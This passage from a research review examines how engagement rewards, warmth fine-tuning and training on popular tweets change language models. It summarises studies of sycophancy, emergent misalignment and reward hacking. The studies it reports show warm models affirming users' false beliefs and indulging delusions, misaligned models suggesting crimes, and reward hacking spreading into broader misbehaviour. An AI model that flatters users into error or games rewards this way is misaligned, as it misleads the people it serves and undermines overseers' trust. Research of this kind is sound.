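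The team then trained a reward model on about 50,000 pairs of subject lines, using click rates to pick the winner in each pair. For each new post, the reward model chose between the post's opening words and a line from ChatGPT. The table shows how each approach changed the number of sessions (visits to Nextdoor) compared with always using the opening words.

| Source of the subject line | Change in sessions |
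|---|---|
| ChatGPT writes it | −6.5% |
| ChatGPT extracts it from the post | −2.8% |
| Reward model chooses between an extracted line and the opening words | +1% |

Some of the winning lines were bleak. "My boyfriend decided to leave me took the only car" beat "Good morning neighbors", and a line about a fire in a condo beat "Friends of ours!" But these lines were much more informative than the greetings they replaced, so people may have clicked because they could tell what the post was about.

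The system had little room to drift far from what users had written. ChatGPT was instructed to extract the most interesting part of a post without editing it, and the system could always use the post's opening words instead. The reward model could favour bad news that a neighbour had posted, but it couldn't make ChatGPT's writing more negative, because it only selected lines and never changed ChatGPT.

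The team also fine-tuned a small GPT-3 model on the winning subject lines. The reward model scored the fine-tuned model's lines at least as high as the opening words in 84% of cases, but most of those lines were identical to the opening words. The team saw no significant improvement over ChatGPT and never tested the fine-tuned model on users. Zeng and colleagues measured clicks, sessions, weekly users and advertising revenue, but not tone.

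### Meta's advertising model

Meta trained a model to write ad text that would get more clicks. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the model, a version of Llama 2 Chat 7B that suggests new wordings for advertisers' own text. Meta first trained it to imitate selected ads, then used reinforcement learning to increase its score from a reward model that predicted clicks. Training included a KL penalty and a length penalty.

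The researchers trained the reward model on past ads for which the advertiser had tried several texts with the same image, title and target audience. These data are better than the unpaired data Meta used for heart reactions, because a popular product or picture can't explain why one text did better than another. The researchers also tried a model that predicted each text's click rate separately, but it was worse at ranking similar texts.

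For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta ran a test with 34,849 advertisers in the United States. It compared the click-trained model with one trained only to imitate ads, so it comes close to isolating the effect of the click reward. Advertisers with the click-trained model had a 6.7% higher click rate (about 3.3% versus 3.1%, p = 0.03) and created 18.5% more variations of their ads.

The extra variations make the result harder to interpret. Facebook's delivery system tends to show the variations that perform best, so more variations could raise the click rate even if the average text was no more appealing. Advertisers also chose which suggestions to use and could edit them first. The people who saw the ads were therefore not responding to a representative sample of the model's writing.

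Jiang and colleagues mainly report clicks and the number of ads and variations. They leave getting the model to follow an advertiser's requested tone to future work. The higher click rate could have come from a more cheerful style, a more urgent one or clearer wording. Advertisers presumably want their products to sound good, so their choices may have kept the ads positive even if the reward favoured something else. Running a sentiment classifier on the two models' unedited suggestions for the same ads would have been a simple way to find out.

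### Posts modelled on past successes

Krishnan and Evans (2025), in *RLNVR*, built a prototype that learns from reactions on the social network Bluesky without publishing its own posts during training. It compares each new post with real ones and bases the reward on

R = max over past posts of (similarity · success)

A post's success depends on how far its reposts, replies and likes exceed the author's usual level, so that famous accounts don't dominate. A new post gets a high reward if it closely resembles at least one successful post.

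Rewarding clicks and reactions pulls the model towards the wording of posts that did well, so the effect on tone depends on whether those posts were cheerful or gloomy. Hostile replies also count towards a post's success, so the model can learn to imitate posts that start arguments.

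## Training for warmth alone

Engagement rewards often make a chatbot warmer, as training on heart reactions did at Meta, but they can also change other things. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Nature*, 2026) trained five assistants to sound warmer without using any reward. The warm versions got more factual questions wrong, especially when users stated a false belief or said they were sad. A later study disputes that warmth was the cause.

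### How the researchers made the models warmer

The researchers started with 1,617 conversations, containing 3,667 replies, from ShareGPT, a public collection of people's chats with ChatGPT. They sampled equally from six kinds of request, including factual questions, advice, creative writing and requests that ChatGPT had refused.

GPT-4o then rewrote each reply to sound as if it came from the user's "closest and most supportive friend". *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025 preprint) includes the instructions, which asked for empathy, reassurance, informal language and validation of the user's feelings. The instructions also told GPT-4o to keep every fact unchanged and not to use emoji. The researchers checked 50 rewritten replies against the originals.

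The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen2.5 32B and GPT-4o to imitate the rewritten replies. Warmth rose sharply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so they compared each original model with its version after two passes. All five models date from 2024, so current assistants may respond differently.

The warmth measure uses GPT-2, an older language model, to estimate how likely a reply is after a phrase such as "My friend said" and after one such as "The stranger said". A reply scores higher if it is relatively more likely after the first phrase. Human raters also found the trained models' replies warmer.

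The factual tests were TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MedQA (medical exam questions, reworded as if about a relative) and 125 questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The models answered in free text, and GPT-4o marked the answers. The researchers also repeated the questions with extra sentences about the user's mood, their relationship with the chatbot or the stakes. They asked these versions both with and without a wrong answer that the user believed.

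In one example from the preprint, someone asks whether Hitler died in Berlin or escaped to Argentina. The warm Mistral model replies, "Let's dive into this intriguing piece of history together," then supports the escape story.

### How many more errors?

Before warmth training, the models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% across tasks. Warmth training raised the average error rate by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA. After adjusting for differences between tasks and models, Ibrahim and colleagues estimated an overall increase of 7.4 points. The range of 10 to 30 points in their abstract fits only the worse combinations of model and question.

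The preprint lists each model's results separately. Averaging them over the five models gives these error rates in percent:

| Question | Starting models | Warm models |
|---|---|---|
| No additions | 18.7 | 25.4 |
| User expresses an emotion | 19.5 | 27.9 |
| User states a false belief | 23.5 | 32.1 |
| User does both | 24.3 | 36.4 |

Across all versions of the questions that included a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the starting models'. Ibrahim and colleagues say the warm models were about 40% more likely to affirm incorrect beliefs, but this includes questions they would have got wrong even without the user's false belief. In the table, stating a false belief raises the error rate by about 5 points in the starting models and nearly 7 in the warm ones. If the user also expresses an emotion, the increases are about 5 and more than 8 points.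 So warmth training did make the models more sycophantic, but most of the additional errors didn't depend on the user's belief.

Sadness made the largest difference of any addition, widening the gap between warm and starting models to 11.9 points. Admiration for the chatbot narrowed it to 5.2. But the effect of sadness varied a lot between models. On questions without a false belief, it increased the gap from 10 to 21 points in Qwen, from 5 to 11 in the larger Llama and from almost nothing to 13 in the smaller one, but reduced it in GPT-4o and Mistral. The average over the five models is therefore a poor guide to how a particular chatbot would respond to a sad user.

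### What the controls rule out

To check whether fine-tuning had caused a general loss of ability, Ibrahim and colleagues tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. The warm models did about as well as the starting models, except that the smaller Llama's MMLU score fell from 63.8% to 55.2%. The errors in the other four models therefore probably don't come from lost knowledge or weaker reasoning.

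The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before, so a general collapse of safety training is an unlikely explanation. This result may not hold for other models. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) used the same kind of warm rewriting on four small models, and two became easier to persuade to answer harmful requests.

Warmth training reduced ordinary refusals in the two Llama models. According to the preprint, the original versions declined about 5% of the medical questions and the warm versions declined 0.4%. The analysis left out declined questions, so the warm versions were scored on some questions that the originals had declined, and these may have been harder. This could account for a few of the Llama models' extra errors, but refusals did not drop similarly in the other three models.

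The warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and shorter replies tended to contain more errors. But adjusting for length reduced the effect of warmth training only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

In the most important control, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen, the larger Llama and GPT-4o on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The error rates of these "cold" models ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than those of the starting models, depending on the model and the type of question. The cold models also made fewer errors than the warm models in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of comparisons.

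If training on these conversations were harmful in itself, the cold models should have got worse too. GPT-4o produced the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones, so any factual mistakes from the first rewriting would probably have carried over. But the cold style isn't a neutral baseline. The larger Llama's accuracy on plain questions rose from 78% to 85% after cold training, so directness may itself improve accuracy and could hide some damage from fine-tuning. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the two styles may differ in more than warmth.

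Finally, the researchers tested whether warmth could increase errors without changes to the weights by using a system prompt to ask three starting models to be warm. The effects were weaker and less consistent than those of training. In the preprint, the warm prompt lowered Qwen's accuracy from 79% to 69% when users stated a false belief. It barely changed the larger Llama's accuracy on those questions and raised it from 78% to 83% on plain ones.

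*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) found similar variation among 13 open models prompted to adopt more or less agreeable personalities. Some, such as Llama 3.1 8B, were considerably more sycophantic with agreeable personalities than with disagreeable ones, while others showed little difference or the opposite pattern.

### Compliments, emoji and delusional users

Another researcher adapted the method to find out which features of a friendly style matter. The researcher used 2,500 opening questions from ShareGPT with new answers by GPT-4o, and added 250 harmful requests with refusals so that a loss of refusals wouldn't confound the results. The researcher trained one model on the original answers, and others on warm rewrites, cold rewrites, or the original answers with only emoji or an opening compliment added.

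The models then held ten-turn conversations with a simulated user whose beliefs became increasingly delusional. A judge model rated how well the models pushed back and how far they went along with the delusions.

The warm model did worse than the neutral control, which was trained on unchanged answers, and the cold model did better. These results agree with those of Ibrahim and colleagues, whose study lacked a neutral control. The model trained on compliments seemed slightly worse than the control, while the effect of emoji was well within the margin of error. A cheerful tone may therefore matter less than reassuring and validating the user.

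The evidence is limited because the researcher used only nine conversation scripts, although each one was run 15 times in the main test. The researcher read some of the transcripts and judged the models more alike than different. For example, both the warm and the neutral model went along with a user who was following mysterious whispers. However, the warm model was more enthusiastic and recommended therapy less often overall.

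Asking for compliments or emoji in a system prompt had a larger effect than training on them. In the training data, the answer after a compliment was unchanged, so the model learned to praise the user and then answer as usual. With a prompt, the compliment could influence the rest of the reply. This suggests that warmth could cause errors by making the model less likely to contradict a user it has just reassured. Training for warmth might instead strengthen a broader sycophantic character, and the experiment couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

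The researcher also had trouble reproducing the original test with false beliefs. After the user suggested a wrong answer, about as many of the model's answers improved as got worse. Some TruthfulQA questions also seemed poorly suited to automatic marking. For example, a model asked what happens if you open an umbrella indoors can be marked wrong just for mentioning the superstition about bad luck. The researcher didn't have the original code or data, so the problem may lie in the attempted replication. But if warm models mention popular beliefs more often, this kind of marking would exaggerate their errors.

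### Did fine-tuning cause the errors?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) present the main challenge in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They argue that fine-tuning on ShareGPT causes much of the damage, whatever the tone, because its long and varied chats differ so much from the short factual questions in the tests. To test this, they fine-tuned three models of about 8 billion parameters each on 15,870 ShareGPT conversations, using either the original replies or warm rewrites. The table shows accuracy in percent.

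| Test | Model | Starting model | Original replies | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.1 | 66 | 64 | 60 |
| | Qwen3 | 54 | 49 | 45 |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 49 | 35 | 44 |
| TruthfulQA | Llama 3.1 | 74 | 65 | 65 |
| | Qwen3 | 82 | 73 | 76 |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 73 | 70 | 71 |
| MedQA | Llama 3.1 | 59 | 57 | 56 |
| | Qwen3 | 66 | 63 | 62 |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 68 | 58 | 59 |

Training on the original replies lowered all nine scores. Compared with the models trained on those replies, the models trained on warm replies did worse on four scores, better on four and the same on one. In these models, warmth caused no consistent loss beyond the loss from fine-tuning on the original replies.

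This is a good reason to include a neutral control, but it doesn't overturn the earlier result. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, which leave little room for tone to influence an answer. The warm models in the *Nature* study mostly kept their scores on multiple-choice questions too, and made their extra errors in free text. Shi and colleagues also trained on nearly ten times as many conversations, at a higher learning rate, which may have caused more general damage. A harmful mismatch between ShareGPT and the tests should also have hurt the cold models, unless their directness made up for it.

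The new study is even less informative about sycophancy. Its test measures how often a model's answer matches the user's opinion, and the starting models' answers already matched it 94–96% of the time, so training for warmth could hardly have raised the rate.

Shi and colleagues also tried 4,803 training examples that resembled the test questions more closely. Training on warm replies to these examples changed the scores on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA by no more than 3 points. But on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, honesty fell by 9 to 23 points in all three models. Training for warmth appears to have caused this drop, although MASK had only 125 questions and gave erratic results. In the ShareGPT experiment, the warm models had scored higher on it than the neutral ones.

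They also criticize the GPT-2 measure of warmth. It matched people's judgments of which of two replies was more empathetic in only 31% of cases, which is worse than guessing. But empathy and warmth aren't quite the same, and human ratings supported the *Nature* study's claim that the models became warmer.

Their experiments with prompts give the clearest evidence that a model can be made warmer without losing accuracy. The warmth prompt from the earlier study raised Llama 3.1 8B's empathy score from 3.5 to 4.7 out of 5 and cut its accuracy on TruthfulQA from 74% to 58%. A prompt that put accuracy first and warmth second raised empathy only to 3.8 but also raised accuracy to 80%. Ibrahim and colleagues don't claim that every way of making a model warm has the same effect on accuracy, and they suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement.

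### From imitating warmth to earning a reward

The warm models learned by imitation, without rewards from an audience. Since GPT-4o was told to preserve the facts, the training replies shouldn't have contained more false claims than the originals. If warmth did cause the errors, they are a form of spillover, in which training on tone changed how accurately the models answered factual questions. In that case, an engagement reward that favours warmth could increase sycophancy even if the audience doesn't care whether answers are correct.

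Whether training for warmth alone would change a model's default tendencies depends partly on the kind of warmth. The rewriting instructions called for validation and reassurance, which are close to agreement. Training on heart reactions made Meta's chatbot use more exclamation marks and blessings, which may be more like adding emoji than agreeing with users.

Cheng and colleagues found that people can also favour agreement regardless of its tone. A developer who monitored only a chatbot's tone could therefore miss an increase in sycophancy.

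The closest experiment to engagement training is a small one by Shi and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning to make Qwen2.5 7B more empathetic. Another language model scored its replies on how well they showed understanding of the user's feelings, expressed care and met the user's needs. The reward also included a smaller term for general quality and a penalty for excessive length.

After 500 steps, the model's empathy score on counselling questions had risen from 3.6 to 3.9 out of 5. Its accuracy fell from 35% to 29% on TriviaQA and its honesty from 26% to 20% on MASK, while its TruthfulQA score stayed at 77% and its MedQA score rose slightly. Rewarding empathy may therefore have done some harm, but the evidence is weak. The fall on MASK is about eight answers, and TriviaQA's strict marking can count a correct answer as wrong because of its wording. Shi and colleagues trained only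 one model, once, and did no comparison run with a neutral reward, so they can't separate the effect of rewarding empathy from that of reinforcement learning in general.

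## Further training on popular posts

An audience can also influence a model by determining which human writing it learns from. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained four assistants further on short tweets with many likes, replies and shares. Compared with copies trained on longer, less popular tweets, these assistants reasoned worse, missed more details in long documents and gave riskier answers to harmful requests. Later training only partly reversed these effects. The assistants' answers to a personality questionnaire also became less agreeable, usually only slightly, but the study didn't measure cheerfulness or flattery.

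A revised version from October 2026 added several controls. The 2026 Conference on Language Modeling has accepted the paper, according to Texas A&M University's *AI models can get brain rot, too* (2026).

### Selecting text instead of rewarding answers

An engagement reward scores the model's own answers. In this study, the model instead learned to predict tweets written by people, which the researchers selected using other people's reactions. The model's starting habits therefore limit the outcome less, because thousands of examples can teach it a habit it never showed before.

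The covariance formula also applies to the selection of tweets. If s is 1 for a tweet the researchers select and 0 for any other, the average of a trait A among the selected tweets differs from its average among all tweets by Cov(A, s)/E[s]. A model that imitates the selected tweets will pick up more of any trait that is stronger in them, which here included negativity. The short, popular tweets had an average negative-sentiment score of 0.175, three times the comparison tweets' 0.058, and scored slightly higher for anger and toxicity. Imitating them should make a model gloomier, unlike training on heart reactions, which made Meta's chatbot more cheerful.

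This is still useful evidence about engagement training, because an audience's reactions influenced what the model learned. None of the tests involved writing tweets, so any change in the scores means the training affected other tasks. The researchers also tried to undo the damage, which few studies of engagement rewards have done.

### Two definitions of junk

Xing and colleagues started with a million public tweets and defined "junk" in two ways:

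- By engagement, junk tweets had fewer than 30 tokens (fragments of text) and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes in total. The comparison tweets had more than 100 tokens and no more than 500 reactions.
- By content, GPT-4o-mini sorted tweets into junk and high quality. Junk included conspiracy theories, clickbait, exaggerated claims and posts showing off a perfect life. The comparison tweets were accurate, thoughtful or educational. The labels matched those of human annotators for 76% of a sample.

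Each set contained about 1.22 million tokens, roughly the length of ten novels. The researchers mixed junk and comparison tweets so that junk made up 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the training text. The starting models, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 0.5B and Qwen3 4B, had already been trained as assistants.

Each model trained on its tweets three times, predicting the next token as in pretraining. It then trained on 5,000 pairs of instructions and answers from Alpaca, a public dataset, to restore its ability to follow instructions. For a fair comparison, the starting models trained on the same 5,000 pairs without any tweets.

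### Effects on reasoning, long documents and safety

ARC-Challenge tests reasoning with multiple-choice questions from school science, and here the models were prompted to think step by step. RULER tests whether a model can find and combine details in texts of about 4,000 tokens. AdvBench consists of harmful instructions, and GPT-4o rated how risky the answers were, so lower scores are better. The table gives the results for the engagement definition.

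| Test | Model | No tweets | Long, less popular tweets | Short, popular tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | Llama 3 8B | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | 88.1 | 88.0 | 83.5 |
| | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 43.3 | 38.1 | 31.4 |
| | Qwen3 4B | 89.9 | 90.3 | 86.4 |
| Long documents | Llama 3 8B | 93.9 | 89.7 | 71.0 |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | 93.3 | 92.9 | 88.6 |
| | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 76.8 | 67.8 | 47.6 |
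| | Qwen3 4B | 95.0 | 94.1 | 93.3 |
| Harmful requests (risk) | Llama 3 8B | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | 37.8 | 43.2 | 44.4 |
| | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 67.0 | 71.2 | 88.0 |
| | Qwen3 4B | 23.2 | 39.0 | 46.4 |

All 12 scores were worse after training on the short, popular tweets than after training on the comparison tweets, but the size of the loss varied widely. Llama lost 15 points on the science questions and 19 on long documents, while Qwen3 lost 4 and 1. Most of the detailed follow-up experiments used only Llama, the most sensitive of the four models, so the effects they found are probably larger than those in a typical model.

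In one example from Texas A&M University, a model declined to explain how to damage someone's reputation, but after training on junk alone, it recommended spreading "lies, gossip, or bad news about them". The junk did not cause all of the loss of caution, though. Llama already had a risk score of 61.4 without training on any tweets, perhaps because the Alpaca examples had weakened its refusals.

More junk generally did more harm. As its share rose from 0% to 20%, 50%, 80% and 100%, Llama's score on the science questions fell from 72.1 to 71.2, 69.3, 64.1 and 57.2. (The abstract gives 74.9 for 0% junk, which doesn't match the detailed results.) The harm also depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. At a tenth of the usual rate, the gap on long documents shrank from 19 points to about 4.

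The larger Llama 3 70B also declined, from 57.8% to 52.7% on the science questions when answering without the step-by-step prompt. The researchers report no comparison run for this model, so some of the loss could come from further training of any kind. The 8-billion-parameter version lost 2.3 points on the same test after training on ordinary web text.

### Popularity, length and content

The short, popular tweets differ from the comparison tweets in both length and popularity. To separate the two effects, Xing and colleagues trained Llama on tweets chosen only by popularity (more than 500 reactions or none) and on tweets chosen only by length (fewer than 30 tokens or more than 100). Each cell in the table lists the figure for the comparison tweets first, then the figure for the junk.

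| Tweets compared | Science questions | Long documents | Harmful requests (risk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and less popular → short and popular | 72.1 → 57.2 | 89.7 → 71.0 | 68.0 → 88.8 |
| No reactions → popular | 70.7 → 54.1 | 83.9 → 70.2 | 64.8 → 71.2 |
| Long → short | 75.2 → 65.2 | 90.1 → 73.2 | 61.2 → 89.8 |
| High quality → junk by content | 76.6 → 67.7 | 93.8 → 86.2 | 83.8 → 84.4 |

Popularity lowered the reasoning score by 16.6 points, compared with 10.0 for length. Length had a somewhat larger effect than popularity on the long-document test and a much larger effect on the safety test. Popularity was therefore a better indicator of the damage than length on only one of these three tests, although the abstract describes it as the better indicator.

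Junk tweets selected by content had weaker effects overall than those selected by engagement. Averaged over the four models, they lowered the science and long-document scores by about 3 points each, compared with 7.5 and 11 points for tweets selected by engagement. Their effect on safety was inconsistent, and even the high-quality tweets left Llama with a risk score of 83.8.

The popularity result is the most relevant to engagement training. It is surprising because popularity was only weakly related to length and to the content labels, so popular tweets must differ in some other way that matters. Xing and colleagues ruled out simple repetition as the explanation, because the short, popular set had fewer duplicate tweets than its comparison set and a similar variety of words. But famous people's tweets get many reactions whatever they contain, so the difference could partly reflect who writes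 popular tweets rather than what audiences like.

Two of the newer controls help show how much of the damage is specific to the junk, which consisted of short, popular tweets. Training Llama on the same amount of C4, a collection of ordinary web text, lowered its science score from 77.2 to 66.6, more than half of the drop from junk. C4 lowered the long-document score by only 3.6 points, compared with 22.9 for junk. After training on randomly chosen tweets, Llama scored 66.8 on science and 76.4 on long documents. Most of the long-document damage could therefore come from tweets in general, which are usually short, while selecting short, popular ones made reasoning considerably worse.

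The result for random tweets also casts doubt on the safety results. Llama's risk score was 83.1 after training on random tweets, compared with 71.2 after popular tweets and 64.8 after tweets with no reactions. A random sample contains both kinds and everything in between, so its score should normally fall between the two. Moderately popular tweets may be the most harmful, but it seems more likely that the safety score varies a lot between training runs.

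Training on popular tweets seems to have hurt Llama's performance on the science questions partly by strengthening a tendency to answer immediately. GPT-4o-mini classified the mistakes of two Llama models, one trained on short tweets and one on short, popular tweets. The first gave no reasoning in about 120 of its 402 wrong answers, and the second in about 375 of its 501. This tendency doesn't fully explain the damage, because Llama also did worse on the version without step-by-step reasoning, scoring 41.6 after short, popular tweets and 46.2 after the comparison tweets.

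### Agreeableness on a questionnaire

Xing and colleagues also gave the models TRAIT, a personality test designed for language models. Each question describes a situation, and the model chooses from several responses, some of which express the trait being tested. A high agreeableness score means the model usually picks the considerate or cooperative option.

They argue that such choices are more informative than asking a model to describe itself. That is reasonable, but choosing an action in a fictional scenario is quite different from talking to a user. A model that chooses the kind option could still write curt replies, or it could choose the selfish one and flatter everyone. The table shows the agreeableness scores.

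| Model | No tweets | Long, less popular | Short, popular | High-quality content | Junk content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 75.6 | 75.3 | 64.3 | 70.6 | 82.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84.8 | 84.7 | 82.0 | 84.3 | 85.9 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 71.6 | 75.1 | 72.8 | 75.9 | 81.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 55.9 | 81.8 | 79.2 | 80.9 | 83.8 |

When junk was defined by engagement, all four models were less agreeable after training on junk tweets than after training on the comparison tweets. The difference was 11 points in Llama and 2 to 3 points in the others. All four were more agreeable after training on junk defined by content, possibly because GPT-4o-mini classified promotional posts and boasts about perfect holidays as junk, and these are often cheerful.

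The direction of change is less consistent when each model is compared with its starting version, which is the relevant comparison for default tendencies. After training on short, popular tweets, agreeableness was lower in Llama and the larger Qwen2.5 but higher in the other two models. Qwen3's rise from 55.9 to 79.2 looks suspicious because its score was about 80 after training on every kind of tweet. Without training on tweets, it scored between 43 and 56 on five of the eight traits, so it may have been choosing partly at random.

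Xing and colleagues also highlight increases in "dark" traits, but the largest is hard to interpret. Llama's psychopathy score rose from 2.2 to 75.7 after training on short, popular tweets. It also rose to 39.7 after training on the comparison tweets, and to only 29.4 when half of the tweets were short and popular. The other three models scored between 1 and 12 after training on short, popular tweets. Because Llama's scores changed so erratically, they probably reflect how it responds to the test more than a new personality.

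The experiments that separated popularity from length didn't include TRAIT, so the fall in agreeableness could come from training on short text rather than popular text. The study also didn't test whether the models praised users more or accepted their false claims. The evidence of spillover is clearest for reasoning and long documents, and weak for friendliness.

Some researchers train models on social media text because they want a less pleasant model. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026) fine-tuned models on such text to make their simulations of online discussions more realistic. The models then generally did better on SimBench, which compares their answers with human opinions, although a model that already did well gained nothing. Matching human opinions is a different goal from reasoning well, so the same kind of training could improve the match while damaging reasoning.

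### Attempts to repair the damage

All the repair attempts started with the Llama model trained only on short, popular tweets. The 5,000 Alpaca examples had already raised its score on long documents from 29.6 to 71.8, but its score on the science questions, without the step-by-step prompt, rose only from 36.6 to 40.9. The same examples raised the science score of the model trained on comparison tweets from 41.8 to 48.0, so the gap between the two models grew slightly, from 5.2 to 7.1 points.

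The researchers then tried three larger treatments:

- They increased the Alpaca training from 5,000 to 50,000 examples, which contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk tweets.
- They trained the model on up to 2.4 million tokens of C4, about twice the amount of junk, and then on instructions.
- They trained it on up to 1.2 million tokens of the long, less popular tweets, again followed by instructions.

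More instruction examples helped more than either kind of clean text, but the best results still fell short of the starting model by 17.3 points on the step-by-step science questions, 9 on long documents and 17.4 on harmful requests. If the baselines match those in the main experiment, the original gaps were 20.0, 22.9 and 27.4 points, so repair removed about 14% of the damage to reasoning, 61% of the damage on long documents and 36% of the increase in risk. These shares are approximate because the paper's baseline scores vary somewhat between experiments.

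Xing and colleagues conclude that the model had deeply internalised the damage. Shuo Xing told Texas A&M University that it is "very hard to recover the model's performance", which fairly describes these attempts. However, matching the starting model is a demanding standard. Training on C4 lowered the science score to 66.6 in a Llama that had never trained on the tweets, so it would be surprising if C4 restored the damaged model to the starting model's 77.2. Alpaca's answers are mostly short and come from an older OpenAI model, so they may also be poor material for teaching step-by-step reasoning.

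The study did not include a model that received the full repair training but no tweets. If such a model also scored well below 77.2, some of the remaining gap would come from the repair material. The researchers chose general data to avoid simply training the model for the tests. A developer would have more options, such as repeating the assistant's original training or adding examples of careful reasoning. Research on other narrow training has found that some changes are easier to reverse.

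The researchers also tried to restore the reasoning without changing the weights, by giving the model a critique of its answer and asking it to revise. When the model wrote its own critiques, it skipped fewer steps but made even more mistakes. With critiques from GPT-4o-mini, the rate of skipped reasoning returned to about the starting model's level after six rounds, and many answers improved. But GPT-4o-mini also pointed out factual and logical errors, so this doesn't show that the model's own reasoning ability was intact.

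The repair experiments provide evidence that damage to reasoning can persist after further training. None of them measured agreeableness, so they don't show whether a change in that trait would last as long.

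## How far narrow training spreads and what reverses it

None of the main experiments on how far the effects of narrow training spread used an engagement reward. Researchers trained models on insecure code, bad advice or the quirks of a reward model, then tested them on other kinds of request. Most of the training material was far more harmful than mild engagement tactics such as extra exclamation marks.

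### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained hidden security flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, but also began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI and extended it to wrong answers in eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. They asked the fine-tuned models 44 general questions and counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Training GPT-4o on wrong answers in any of the subjects made it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct answers did not. In an example from OpenAI's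 *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a user needs money quickly, and a model trained on wrong car maintenance advice suggests robbing a bank or starting a Ponzi scheme.

Wang and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiment is the most relevant here, because an engagement reward also gives the model a score rather than an example to copy. They rewarded o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, for wrong answers in four subjects. This also caused broad misalignment, and the effect was larger in a version that had never had safety training. Safety training had made no clear difference when the models learned by imitation. Wang and colleagues suggest that the starting model's behaviour matters more in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own answers. The covariance formula leads to the same expectation.

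In mixtures of good and bad health advice, 25% bad advice was enough to cause some misalignment, but insecure code had to make up 75% of its mixture to have that effect.

The size of the effect depends on both the model and the data. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, note that Betley and colleagues found a much weaker effect in the Qwen2.5 models than in GPT-4o. In their own tests, fine-tuning Qwen2.5 7B on insecure code raised its rate of misaligned answers to general questions from 0.1% to 4%. Fine-tuning the same model on harmful legal, medical or security advice raised the rate to between 20% and 26%, so the weak result with code came largely from the data rather than from Qwen's robustness. Secure code also raised the rate, to 1.3%, which suggests that fine-tuning can slightly increase misalignment even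 when the examples are good.

Misalignment can spread broadly but unevenly. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that it varied between test questions. A model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training helped predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. A test with only a few questions could therefore be misleading about how far misalignment had spread.

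### Characters inside the model

To find out why the effects of narrow training spread, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognisable ideas. They identified features that became more active after training on wrong answers. They then *steered* the model, which means adding a feature to its internal activity or subtracting it while the model writes.

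The most powerful feature normally activates on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding this "toxic persona" feature to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned versions behave better. The researchers propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining. Imitating a bad one makes wrong answers more likely, so training on wrong answers strengthens that character, which then affects the model's answers on every subject.

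Later work supports and extends this explanation. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found related features in four open models, and steering with a single one produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. Harmful training also weakens some features, and OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that strengthening several of these again could re-align the misaligned models.

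OpenAI suggests predicting the effects of training by asking "What sort of person would excel at the task we're training on" and how that person would behave elsewhere. Someone who excels at earning hearts might be an affectionate friend who is also too kind about bad code. Someone who excels at earning clicks might be a tabloid editor. This method is useful for generating predictions, but several characters could excel at the same task, and a model could also learn to add exclamation marks without changing its character.

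Earlier training probably influences which of these happens. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) trained models on documents about a specification of how they should behave, before alignment fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values if the specifications in their documents differed. The effects of the same heart reward might therefore spread widely in one assistant and hardly at all in another.

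### Reward hacking

Engagement training resembles reward hacking more than it resembles training on bad advice, because the developers don't want the side effects. Meta's researchers, for example, didn't want their chatbot to say goodbye to people who had just said hello.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), concludes that reward hacking generalises readily and that the resulting misbehaviour can survive later safety training. Kaczér and colleagues cite *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that even harmless reward hacks can cause emergent misalignment.

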